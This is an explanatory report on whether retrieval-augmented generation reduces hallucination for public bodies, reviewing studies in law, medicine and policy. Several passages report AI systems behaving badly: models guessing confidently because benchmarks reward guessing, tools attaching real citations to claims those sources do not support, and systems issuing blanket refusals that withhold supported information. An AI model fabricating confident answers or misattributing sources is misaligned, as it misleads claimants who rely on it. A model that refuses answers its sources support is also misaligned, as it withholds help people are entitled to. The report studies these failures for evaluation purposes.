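# Does Retrieval-Augmented Generation Reduce Hallucination, and What Must Be Checked Before a Public Body Deploys It?

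## How a document-grounded system answers a question, and what counts as a hallucination

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system fetches passages from a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by predicting one word or word fragment after another. The collection might be Wikipedia, for example, or a ministry's guidance. Public bodies are interested in RAG because people ask about benefits, taxes and permits in their own words, while the answers are scattered across official web pages. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about its guidance, uses RAG.

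In this report, a grounded system is a question-answering system that uses RAG. A standalone model is a model that answers from its training alone, without retrieved documents or web search.

For example, suppose a government pays a housing benefit to people with an income below 30,000 a year. The limit does not apply to carers (people who look after a disabled relative). The limit is on one page of the government's website, "Who can claim housing benefit", and the exception is on another, "Help for carers". Until last year the limit was 25,000, and the page with that old limit is still online.

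### Why a standalone model gets official rules wrong

The most basic problem is that models learn rare facts poorly. Training adjusts a model slightly with each piece of text, so a fact that appears only once has hardly any effect compared with one that appears thousands of times. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey the research on rare facts in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. The expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often it occurs in the training text, and later adjustments from more common material can overwrite it. They report that models that do well on standard bar exam questions frequently hallucinate (produce false statements presented as fact) about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. *RPDR* (2026) notes that models also tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. For example, a model asked about the income limit for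 a small country's housing benefit may well give the limit for a larger country.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quantify this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They give a lower bound for the rate of false answers after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate its training text. The rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which is usually close to true at that stage and less so after further training. An income limit is similar to a birthday, since nothing in the logic of housing policy requires it to be 30,000 rather than 28,000. A later paper on the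 same theory, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, mentions town meeting notes as a likely source of one-off facts. Public bodies produce many documents of that kind. They also hold documents that no developer has seen, such as internal manuals for caseworkers, and a standalone model can only guess what those contain.

Models can also give outdated answers, because developers train each one on text up to a cutoff date and release it afterwards. A newer model has a later cutoff, but it too will miss any changes after that date. The date itself is uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used text of different ages. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, show how this affects legal answers. Before 1 January 2025, a German tenant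 who wanted to object to a notice of termination on grounds of hardship had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since then an email has been enough. A model that learned the old provision will tell a tenant who sent an email in February 2025 that the objection is invalid, and the tenant may give up their home as a result. Prior and colleagues wrote 312 questions whose answers depend on amendments like this one, and found that models answering on their own did severely worse where the law had changed after their cutoff.

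None of this would matter so much if models said "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues explain why they often don't. Most of the tests by which developers compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, and an honest "I don't know" is worth zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. The incentive is not a law of nature, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. (Abstention means declining to answer, or stating that the documents do not settle the question.)

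On questions about government, though, standalone models almost never abstain. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, generated 22,066 questions and expected answers from the pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website, and tested 11 standalone models on a portion of them. With no examples to guide them, the models abstained on between 0% and 1.4% of questions. Some of even these were false detections, because the program that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. Average agreement with the expected answers ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The medians were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, so a typical answer was good and a minority were very bad. A language model wrote the expected answers, so the scores are approximate, but the pattern is awkward for a public service because unreliable answers are worded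 as confidently as reliable ones.

### From the question to the answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model, which stores knowledge in its numerical parameters, to a searchable index of 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. For each question, the system retrieved a handful of passages and produced its answer from them. Lewis and colleagues trained the search component and the language model together, whereas most builders today take a finished model and paste the passages into its input. In both designs, replacing the index changes what the system can answer without retraining, which is the property that matters most to an institution with changing rules.

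Before anyone asks a question, staff choose the corpus, the set of documents from which the system may answer. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, describe a specialised search system by the combination of its users, their task and its content. This is useful when choosing a corpus, because a manual that suits caseworkers may baffle claimants. Staff also have to decide what to do with old versions. If last year's housing benefit page stays in the corpus, the system can quote it. Prior and colleagues kept every version of each provision with the dates it was in force, worked out the date of the events in the question, and searched only the versions valid on that date. For a system that answers only about current rules, removing the old page is simpler.

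Software then splits the documents into passages, which many papers call "chunks". These are the units that the system will store and retrieve. Short passages make search more precise but can leave out a sentence needed to understand them. Long passages keep more context but bring in irrelevant text and take up more of the model's limited input. A split in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. In the housing benefit example, no way of splitting will help, because the limit and the exception are on different pages.

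Next, an embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even if they share few words. For example, the embedding of "Looking after my mum" should be close to that of "carers". The system stores the embeddings in a vector database, which can quickly find the entries closest to a given embedding.

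When a question comes in, the system makes an embedding of that too. The retriever, the part of the system that selects passages, then looks for the closest ones. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers drawn as arrows from the same point:

$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\| \, \|p\|}$$

Here q and p are the embeddings of the question and a passage, each a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

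Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question "What is the income limit for housing benefit?" has the embedding (1, 1). Passage A, which gives the limit of 30,000, has (2, 1), and passage B, which gives the exception for carers, has (0, 1). For A, the top of the fraction is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 and the bottom is √2 × √5, or about 3.16, so the similarity is 0.95. For B, the top is 1×0 + 1×1 = 1 and the bottom is √2 × 1, or about 1.41, so the similarity is 0.71. Passage A scores higher, so if the system keeps only the best passage, the language model does not receive the exception for carers.

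The measure also does not reflect whether a rule is still in force. Last year's page has nearly the same wording as this year's, so it will score nearly the same. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out that a legal text can closely resemble the question and still come from the wrong place or period, or apply only under conditions that the user does not meet.

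Many systems add re-ranking, a second and slower scoring of the passages that the retriever has found. A re-ranking model processes the question and a passage together, which judges relevance better than comparing two embeddings made separately but takes too much computation to do for the whole corpus. So the retriever might supply fifty candidates and the re-ranker keep the best five. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment on re-rankers in which passages rose in the ranking when researchers attached later dates to them without changing the content. That would help the current housing benefit page rank above the old one, but it would do harm if the user were asking about a claim from last year.

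The system then assembles the prompt, which is the full text given to the language model. It normally contains the question, the chosen passages with labels, and instructions such as "Answer only from these passages. If they do not settle the question, say so." The language model, called the generator in this role, writes the answer. Magesh and colleagues compare answering with the passages supplied to taking an open-book exam instead of a closed-book one.

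A system that retrieves documents can still draw on what its language model learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy out text. For a public body it is also a risk, because an obsolete income limit from the training data can get into an answer in the same way.

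The last step is to add citations. Either the generator writes the label of a passage beside each statement, or a separate program matches statements to passages afterwards. A working link shows little more than that the page exists. Magesh and colleagues asked one legal tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion.

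### Accuracy, groundedness and completeness

An answer is accurate if it is true under the rules in force. It is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, which many papers call "faithfulness". It is complete if it contains every fact the user needs, including exceptions and thresholds. An answer can have any one of these qualities without the others.

Suppose someone with an income of 27,000 asks whether they can claim the housing benefit, and the retriever returns last year's page. The system replies that they cannot, because the limit is 25,000, and links to the page. The answer is false because the page is out of date, even though the passage fully supports it. A check that only compares answers with passages will miss this error.

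Now suppose the retriever finds only a page about filling in the form, and the generator supplies the figure of 30,000 from its training. The answer is true but ungrounded, so staff cannot trace the figure to a document or correct it by editing one. If the limit rises next year, the system may keep giving 30,000 even after staff update the website.

A true but incomplete answer can do the most damage, because it looks right to everybody. A woman who earns 32,000 and looks after her disabled mother asks what the income limit is. The system answers 30,000 and links to the current page, which supports that figure, but it leaves out the exception for carers. She assumes she can't claim and never applies. The system had no way of knowing about her mother, because she didn't mention her. People don't mention facts they don't yet know are important, which is a reason to include the exception whether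 or not anyone asks for it.

American court rules provide a similar, real example. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A rule on civil appeals does set a 30-day deadline, but a neighbouring provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes, 30 days" would cite a real and relevant source but be wrong for this person.

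Taranukhin and Shwartz conclude that evaluators should test for what they call legal warrant. The source must exist, be current, have the legal standing the answer attributes to it, apply to the person's circumstances and support the particular claim. In a small pilot, they wrote 18 answers to six difficult prompts and checked 42 claim-source pairs. Answers that gave the default rule cited real, relevant sources but often failed the other requirements. The researchers wrote the answers by hand to bring out such failures, so the pilot doesn't measure how common they are in practice. It does show that a checker who confirms only that a source is real and relevant will miss them. Taranukhin and Shwartz are equally critical of systems that refuse every question, because a blanket refusal withholds information that the sources support.

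### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Researchers define "hallucination" in several ways. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean a plausible falsehood, though they mention a common alternative, text that has no basis in the training data or the prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on a narrower class, "confabulations", which are both incorrect and arbitrary. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, review a distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something, possibly true, that the source does not contain. The figure of 30,000 that the generator supplied from its training is therefore a hallucination under some of these definitions and a correct answer under others.

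For an institution that publishes answers with links, the most useful definition is the one that Magesh and colleagues adopted for their test of legal tools, which hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. A hallucination, in their sense, is a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. They first code each response as correct, incorrect or refused. They then code the correct ones as grounded (a valid source backs the key statements), misgrounded (the answer cites a source that does not back them) or ungrounded (the answer cites nothing). Applied to the question "What is the income limit for housing benefit?", the scheme gives these results:

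| Correctness | Groundedness | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | "30,000", citing the current page | Accurate |
| Correct | Misgrounded | "30,000", citing a page about parking permits | Hallucination |
| Correct | Ungrounded | "30,000", with no citation | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Not coded | "25,000", citing last year's page | Hallucination |
| Refused | Not coded | "I cannot answer that question" | Incomplete |

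Magesh and colleagues call an answer "incomplete" when the tool refuses or cites nothing, rather than when it leaves out an exception. They code a partly correct answer as correct, so the reply that misled the carer would count as accurate. They also use "grounded" more strictly than is usual in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it follows the documents supplied, even if those documents are unsuitable. They require the source to govern the question.

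Companies that sell these tools have used the term even more loosely. Magesh and colleagues found that one executive at Thomson Reuters, a large legal publisher, apparently used "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for plausible responses that are completely false. LexisNexis, its main competitor, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. This was true to the extent that the links led to real documents, but a tool could meet that standard by citing the same real case in reply to every question, even when the case was irrelevant.

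The hallucination rate for the five answers in the table depends on the definition used. The rates below assume that the retriever found the current page only for the answer labelled accurate. Under the definition that Magesh and colleagues use, two of the five answers are hallucinations, or 40%. If only false statements about the rule count, the rate is 20%. If the definition is answers that the retrieved passages do not support, the rate is again 40%, but the count now includes the uncited answer and excludes the one with the wrong limit. If only invented sources count, the rate is zero. Leaving the refusal out of the total raises the original 40% to 50%.

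The unit of counting matters just as much. Majithia and colleagues score each claim in an answer separately, while Magesh and colleagues judge the response as a whole. An answer with twenty claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 5% on the first method and counts as a complete failure on the second. Comparing a supplier's rate with a published one therefore requires knowing how each was counted, and the comparison is worthless if the supplier cannot explain its figure. The same difficulty arises in medicine, where the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* does not pool the results of its 21 sources, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

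## Comparing answers with and without retrieval

Studies count hallucinations differently, so comparing one study's retrieval system with another study's standalone model proves little. The useful studies test the same model with and without retrieved documents and grade both sets of answers the same way. Their results range from a tenfold drop in hallucination to a slight loss of accuracy.

### What a fair comparison needs

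The answers with and without retrieval should come from the same model. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the documents or the model made the difference. This problem arises, for example, when researchers compare GPT-4 with commercial legal tools. Both runs also need the same questions, instructions and rule for scoring refusals. If a system with retrieval declines the hardest third of the questions and researchers score only the answers it gives, it will look better than a model without retrieval that attempted them all.

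The same graders should also mark both runs, ideally without knowing which answers were produced with retrieved documents. They should judge whether each answer is true by comparing it with a reference answer that an expert has written or checked. Agreement with the retrieved passages cannot replace this check, because an answer can be true even when the passages don't support it.

The source of the test questions affects the comparison, and is easy to overlook. Questions that researchers write from the documents in the corpus favour retrieval, because the corpus contains every answer. If the questions come from elsewhere, the corpus may lack some of the answers, and the grounded system can only decline those questions or answer them incorrectly. Real claimants will ask some questions that the corpus can answer and some that it can't.

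A model with a search tool may not use it. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a search tool and 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government information in Canada, the United States and Australia. DeepSeek V3.2 searched on 99.8% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash on only 13.5%. Gemini 3 Flash's score "with search" therefore mostly measures how well it answers from memory.

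### Ten questions on public health policy

Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, ran a test that looks close to what a public body would want. They used official policy guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. The model answered ten questions in three ways: without retrieval, with the three passages closest to the question, and with three passages that a re-ranking model had picked from ten candidates.

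The paper scores each answer from 0 to 1 for relevance and for groundedness. It reports average groundedness of 0.35 without retrieval, 0.62 with basic retrieval and 0.80 with re-ranking, and concludes that re-ranking improved groundedness by 28% over basic retrieval. But the scores it prints for each question give a different average.

| Question | Alone | Basic retrieval | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
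| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average, recalculated | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Average, as published | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The re-ranked scores average 0.70. The relevance scores for basic retrieval average 0.80, but the table lists 0.70, so it probably swaps the two averages. With the correct figures, re-ranking improved groundedness by about 13% and barely changed relevance.

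Even the 13% is unreliable. Re-ranking helped on four questions, made no difference on three and did harm on three (questions 4, 5 and 7). Nearly all of the average gain comes from question 8, about laws on reporting infectious diseases, where basic retrieval fetched irrelevant passages and scored zero.

Because each question has a score under every set-up, a 95% interval for the average difference can be calculated from the question-by-question differences. For basic retrieval against none, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.51, so retrieval probably raised the score, but the true gain could be negligible or large. For re-ranking against basic retrieval, the interval runs from about -0.17 to 0.33, which includes both no effect and a noticeable loss. Re-ranking may well help on documents like these, but ten questions are too few to tell.

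### Why agreement with the documents is a poor yardstick

The jump from 0.35 to 0.62 has a different weakness. The researchers scored answers on how closely they followed a set of passages, but the standalone model, unlike the one with retrieval, never received those passages.

The first of the ten questions asks how a city health department that has identified obesity as a major problem should reframe it to support policy action. The standalone model defined obesity as a chronic disease. Given re-ranked passages, it said that the department should reframe obesity as a lack of access to fresh fruit and vegetables, as the CDC's framework suggests. Maharjan and Yadav label the standalone answer a hallucination, although they also describe it as a correct medical definition. It deserves a low mark because it doesn't answer the question, but a good answer based on another sound source would also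 have lost marks for groundedness. Part of the measured gain is real and part follows automatically from showing the model the text it will be marked against, and the scores can't separate the two.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction and hide a real benefit. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test on financial regulations that used a score called RePASs. The score rises when the passages support the answer's sentences and when the answer covers the obligations in the passages, and it falls when the answer and passages contradict each other. The researchers ran two models without passages, then scored the answers against passages that the models had not seen. Qwen2.5 scored 0.657 alone and 0.668 with retrieval, while Teuken scored 0.662 alone and 0.673 with retrieval.

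Those figures show almost no benefit from retrieval, but when the researchers read the standalone answers, they found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. Vague statements scored well because the passages nearly always contained some sentence that supported them, and an answer that makes no claim about a specific provision contains little that the passages could contradict. The researchers advise against ranking systems by this score alone and conclude that the main benefit of retrieval in their setting is that staff can trace an answer to a provision.

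For a public body, a supplier's groundedness score therefore can't answer the question of whether retrieval makes answers more accurate. That takes reference answers.

### Three hundred questions on AI policy

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) did use reference answers. Its corpus was AGORA, an archive of 947 laws, regulations, standards and guidelines on artificial intelligence, which AGORA's curators had divided by hand into 7,893 passages. The researchers wrote 300 questions and answers from factual statements in a policy blog run by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, with help from some of the blog's contributors. The main model was again a version of Mistral-7B.

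They also tried to improve the system by training the retriever on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and the generator on pairs of answers in which a person had marked the better one.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.581 |
| With the standard retriever | 0.605 |
| With the trained retriever | 0.580 |
| With the standard retriever and trained generator | 0.601 |
| With the trained retriever and trained generator | 0.559 |
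| GPT-5.4 with neither retrieval nor web search | 0.777 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 0.024, or about seven more right answers in 300. Training the retriever eliminated the gain, and training both parts made the system slightly worse than the model alone.

This happened even though the trained retrievers did better on several standard measures, such as how high they placed the first relevant passage. The system passed the top 20 passages to the generator, and the trained retrievers had only 48% to 51% of the relevant passages in their top 20, compared with 59% for the standard retriever. The comparison slightly favours the standard retriever, because the researchers labelled only passages that it had found. A team that checked only the top of the list would have concluded that training had improved retrieval.

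The questions created a further problem because the blog discussed recent policies, not all of which were in AGORA. One question was which section of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual American defence law, allowed the creation of AI research institutes. The archive had only earlier years' acts, so the retriever returned those, and the generator sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law. Another question was about the role of the public sector in South Korea, on which the archive had nothing. The retriever returned passages about the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the generator described them as South Korean policy.

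Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps put the grounded systems at a disadvantage. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much retrieval helps when the right document is present, and a separate score for questions where it was present would be more informative. The result does realistically show what happens when a corpus is out of date. If the government changes its housing benefit in April and staff don't update the corpus until June, the corpus will lack the right document for every question asked in May about the new rules.

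GPT-5.4, a far larger model from OpenAI, scored at least 17 points higher than every version of the Mistral system without using any documents from the archive. The researchers did not run GPT-5.4 with the AGORA passages, which might have raised its score to 0.9 or lowered it, so the study can't support buying a better model instead of using retrieval. The blog is also public, so GPT-5.4 may have learned some of the answers from the articles that supplied the questions, an advantage it would not have with an internal manual. The result does show that the choice of model can matter much more than adding a retriever, and that giving a weak model documents does not make it a substitute for a strong one.

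### Medicine and law, with experts as graders

In medicine, two studies with expert graders came to nearly opposite conclusions.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, gave 200 questions to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Half the questions came from real patients and half were in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts judged the answers and the retrieved passages. With retrieval, the share of answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share that covered every essential fact fell by 2.5 percentage points for both models.

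The differences are small (12, 2 and 5 answers out of 200), and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factually correct, so repeating the comparison might reverse them. But the results show no sign of the improvement people usually expect from retrieval.

This happened because only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none was. The retriever searched a large mixed collection, including research abstracts, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines, and returned 16 passages for each question. Where it found support for an essential fact and the model cited it, retrieval helped. GPT-4o covered 71.7% of such facts, compared with 68.2% when it answered alone, and Llama covered 56.9% compared with 50.5%. Where the retriever found no support, Llama's coverage dropped from 51.3% to 44.8%. The irrelevant passages seem to have led it to leave out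 facts that it included when it answered alone.

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on fifty questions about a single document, the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth. An automated grader (a language model that scores other models' answers) found hallucinations in 42% of the answers given without the guideline and 4% of those given with it. All five models improved. GPT-5's rate, for example, fell from 28% to 4%.

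Accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.64 points on average. The three weaker models gained between 0.72 and 0.94. The two strongest, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, gained 0.36 and 0.30, and the intervals for both just include zero. But on 25 further questions from the same guideline, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64, both clearly more than chance would produce. How much a strong model gains evidently depends on whether the questions require information it lacks.

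The evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination is convincing, since the effect appears in every model, but the tenfold size of the drop is much less certain. The reference answers came from the guideline, so the models with retrieval had access to the source used to grade them. The researchers deleted all citations to hide which answers used retrieval, but the three surgeons who graded them still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely more on the automated grader, but they had checked it against the same surgeons, so its grades may reflect the surgeons' expectations. The rates also vary a great deal with the grading. In an earlier round, the reviewers found hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers from Mistral Small without the guideline, while the automated grader later put that model's rate at 36%.

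The two studies differ mostly in how well their retrievers worked. The German system's top five passages had a recall of 92%, measured against the sections that held the answers. Kim and colleagues found that their 16 passages together supported only a third of the essential facts. A government website with thousands of pages of uneven age is somewhere between one guideline and a medical library, and staff can make it more like the guideline by keeping the corpus small and current. Kim and colleagues also improved accuracy by filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the queries. Llama gained 12 points on one harder multiple-choice test and 8.2 on another. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 on the same tests, but nothing on three others where it already did well.

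Other clinical results are just as mixed. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reviews several, including a test on radiology questions in which retrieval removed every hallucination, and another on antibiotics to prevent heart infections in which it lowered two models' accuracy and left a third's unchanged.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the statutes and precedents that models cited in exam essays. When the researchers added the text of statutes to the prompt, the share of false references fell from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, but only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. Across all the essays, 66.9% of references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. Supplying statutes does not stop a model from inventing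 court decisions, and a public body whose corpus covers the legislation but not the appeal rulings can expect the same gap.

### Stronger models with search or documents

Most of the models discussed so far are small or old, and institutions can now buy much better ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that were among the best at the time, with and without web search. Unlike retrieval over a fixed corpus, web search can return anything on the open web, good or bad. Each conversation had three questions, and the model had to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated grader then opened the sources and checked whether they existed and supported the claims. For coding questions, it checked whether the software packages and functions in the answer were real. The table gives the percentage of claims (or, for coding, of whole responses) that were hallucinations.

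| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking alone | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

The averages show a large benefit from search, but the scoring puts models without it at a disadvantage. A model citing from memory may make a true statement but attach the wrong paper to it, and this test counts that as a hallucination. In coding, the only subject where scores did not depend on citations, search halved the hallucination rate for GPT-5.2-thinking and slightly raised it for Claude Opus 4.5. On legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2-thinking.

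With search, the models were much better at citing real sources than at describing them accurately. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share whose source did not support the claim from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to file formats, since the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. Many public bodies publish their most detailed rules as PDFs, so it is worth checking whether a system can open them before attributing unsupported claims to the model.

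Two further studies from 2026 show how much the benefit depends on the subject. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions on nuclear fusion and marked the answers partly by checking the numbers and algebra. Retrieval improved a smaller model's score but made no statistically significant difference to that of a frontier model (one of the most capable available). They advise measuring what a model already knows, and what retrieval adds, before paying for specialised training.

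*CORTEX* (2026) reports almost the reverse for GPT-5.4. The questions required the model to connect facts from two obscure documents. GPT-5.4 answered 47.2% of them correctly from memory and 96.1% when given the right two documents. The second figure is an upper limit, because a real system has to find the documents first. A single search raised the eight models' scores by between 0.3 and 37.6 points, and even with repeated searches they scored well below what they achieved when given the right documents. A large model has probably learned fusion physics from textbooks and journals, but an institution's own rules, especially the exceptions, are more like the obscure documents.

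### When retrieval helps and when it does harm

*Know Before You Fetch* (2026) introduces two rates that help to make sense of these results. The rescue rate is how often passages turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the harm rate is how often they turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy alone, r the share of its wrong answers that retrieval rescues and h the share of its right answers that retrieval harms, then:

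$$\text{accuracy with retrieval} = a(1-h) + (1-a)r$$

The same retriever can make a weak model more accurate and a strong one less accurate. Suppose retrieval corrects half of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A model that is right 50% of the time rises to 72.5%, but one that is right 90% of the time rises only to 90.5%, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. If retrieval spoils 10% of right answers instead, the weak model still improves, to 70%, while the strong one falls to 86%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, retrieval improves accuracy only if the percentage of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the percentage of right answers it spoils.

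The corpus affects both rates. In the same study, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 54.1% of a set of trivia questions correctly on its own. With five passages from documents that came with the question set, it answered 84.1% correctly. Replacing only those passages with five from Wikipedia lowered its accuracy to 55.5%.

Retrieval helps most when the model can't know the answer and the corpus contains it. Internal manuals are the clearest case, followed by rules that changed after the model's cutoff date, like the German tenancy law that Prior and colleagues tested. Retrieval also helps with dates and figures. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that searched the web when it was unsure and then checked its own claims. The version with search won 83.7% of comparisons on questions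 about who held a post between certain dates, and 78.0% on numerical facts. The checking may account for some of those wins.

Local rules should be another strong case for retrieval because models are least likely to have learned them, but searching the open web also works worst for these rules. The models that Liu and colleagues tested could search the web, and they averaged 65.6% on questions about federal government and 56.7% on questions about local government. The researchers traced 72.1% of all failures to retrieval. A local authority has an advantage because it holds the pages itself and can put them in the corpus.

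Retrieval helps strong models least on questions about widely documented subjects, such as the standard medical exam questions that GPT-4o could already answer. An institution may still want retrieval for these questions so that staff can trace and correct the answers.

Retrieval does harm when it supplies something plausible but wrong, such as the 2025 defence law instead of the 2026 one, or last year's housing benefit page. Questions with a false premise are a related danger, and Haque and colleagues found that their system still tended to answer them as if the premise were true. For example, someone might ask when the housing benefit limit rose to 40,000, which it never did. The retriever will return pages about the limit, and the generator may supply a date as if those pages contained the answer.

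A public body can measure both rates by running its test questions through its chosen model twice, once with its own documents and once without, and marking both sets of answers against the same reference answers. The answers that retrieval made worse are worth reading closely.

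## How often grounded systems still answer wrongly

Some answers will still be wrong even when retrieval makes a model more accurate, and an institution needs to know roughly how many. The most careful evidence comes from law, because graders with legal training can check answers against statutes and judgments. In legal tests since 2024, from about 4% to nearly half of answers have contained an error.

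### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, tested three commercial products in the spring of 2024. Lexis+ AI searches the full LexisNexis collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, searches a similar collection. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practical articles written by the company's lawyers. The team also asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents, and told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless it had to.

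The researchers preregistered the test's 202 questions, filing them in a public archive before running them, so they could not pick questions they already knew the tools would fail. They later reworded a few to draw out a factual answer, but leaving those out barely changed the results.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
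| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether disability law in one federal court region makes employers help with a difficult commute |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight can be charged with stealing it from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular court opinion |

One of three graders marked each response by hand as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, then marked 48 responses again and chose the same label for 85.4%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when graders always agree, was 0.77. That agreement is good for legal work, but the graders still disagreed often enough that a gap of two or three percentage points between tools means little.

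The last column below leaves out incomplete answers (refusals and answers without citations) and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

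With 202 questions, the 95% interval for the hallucination rate is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and about 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

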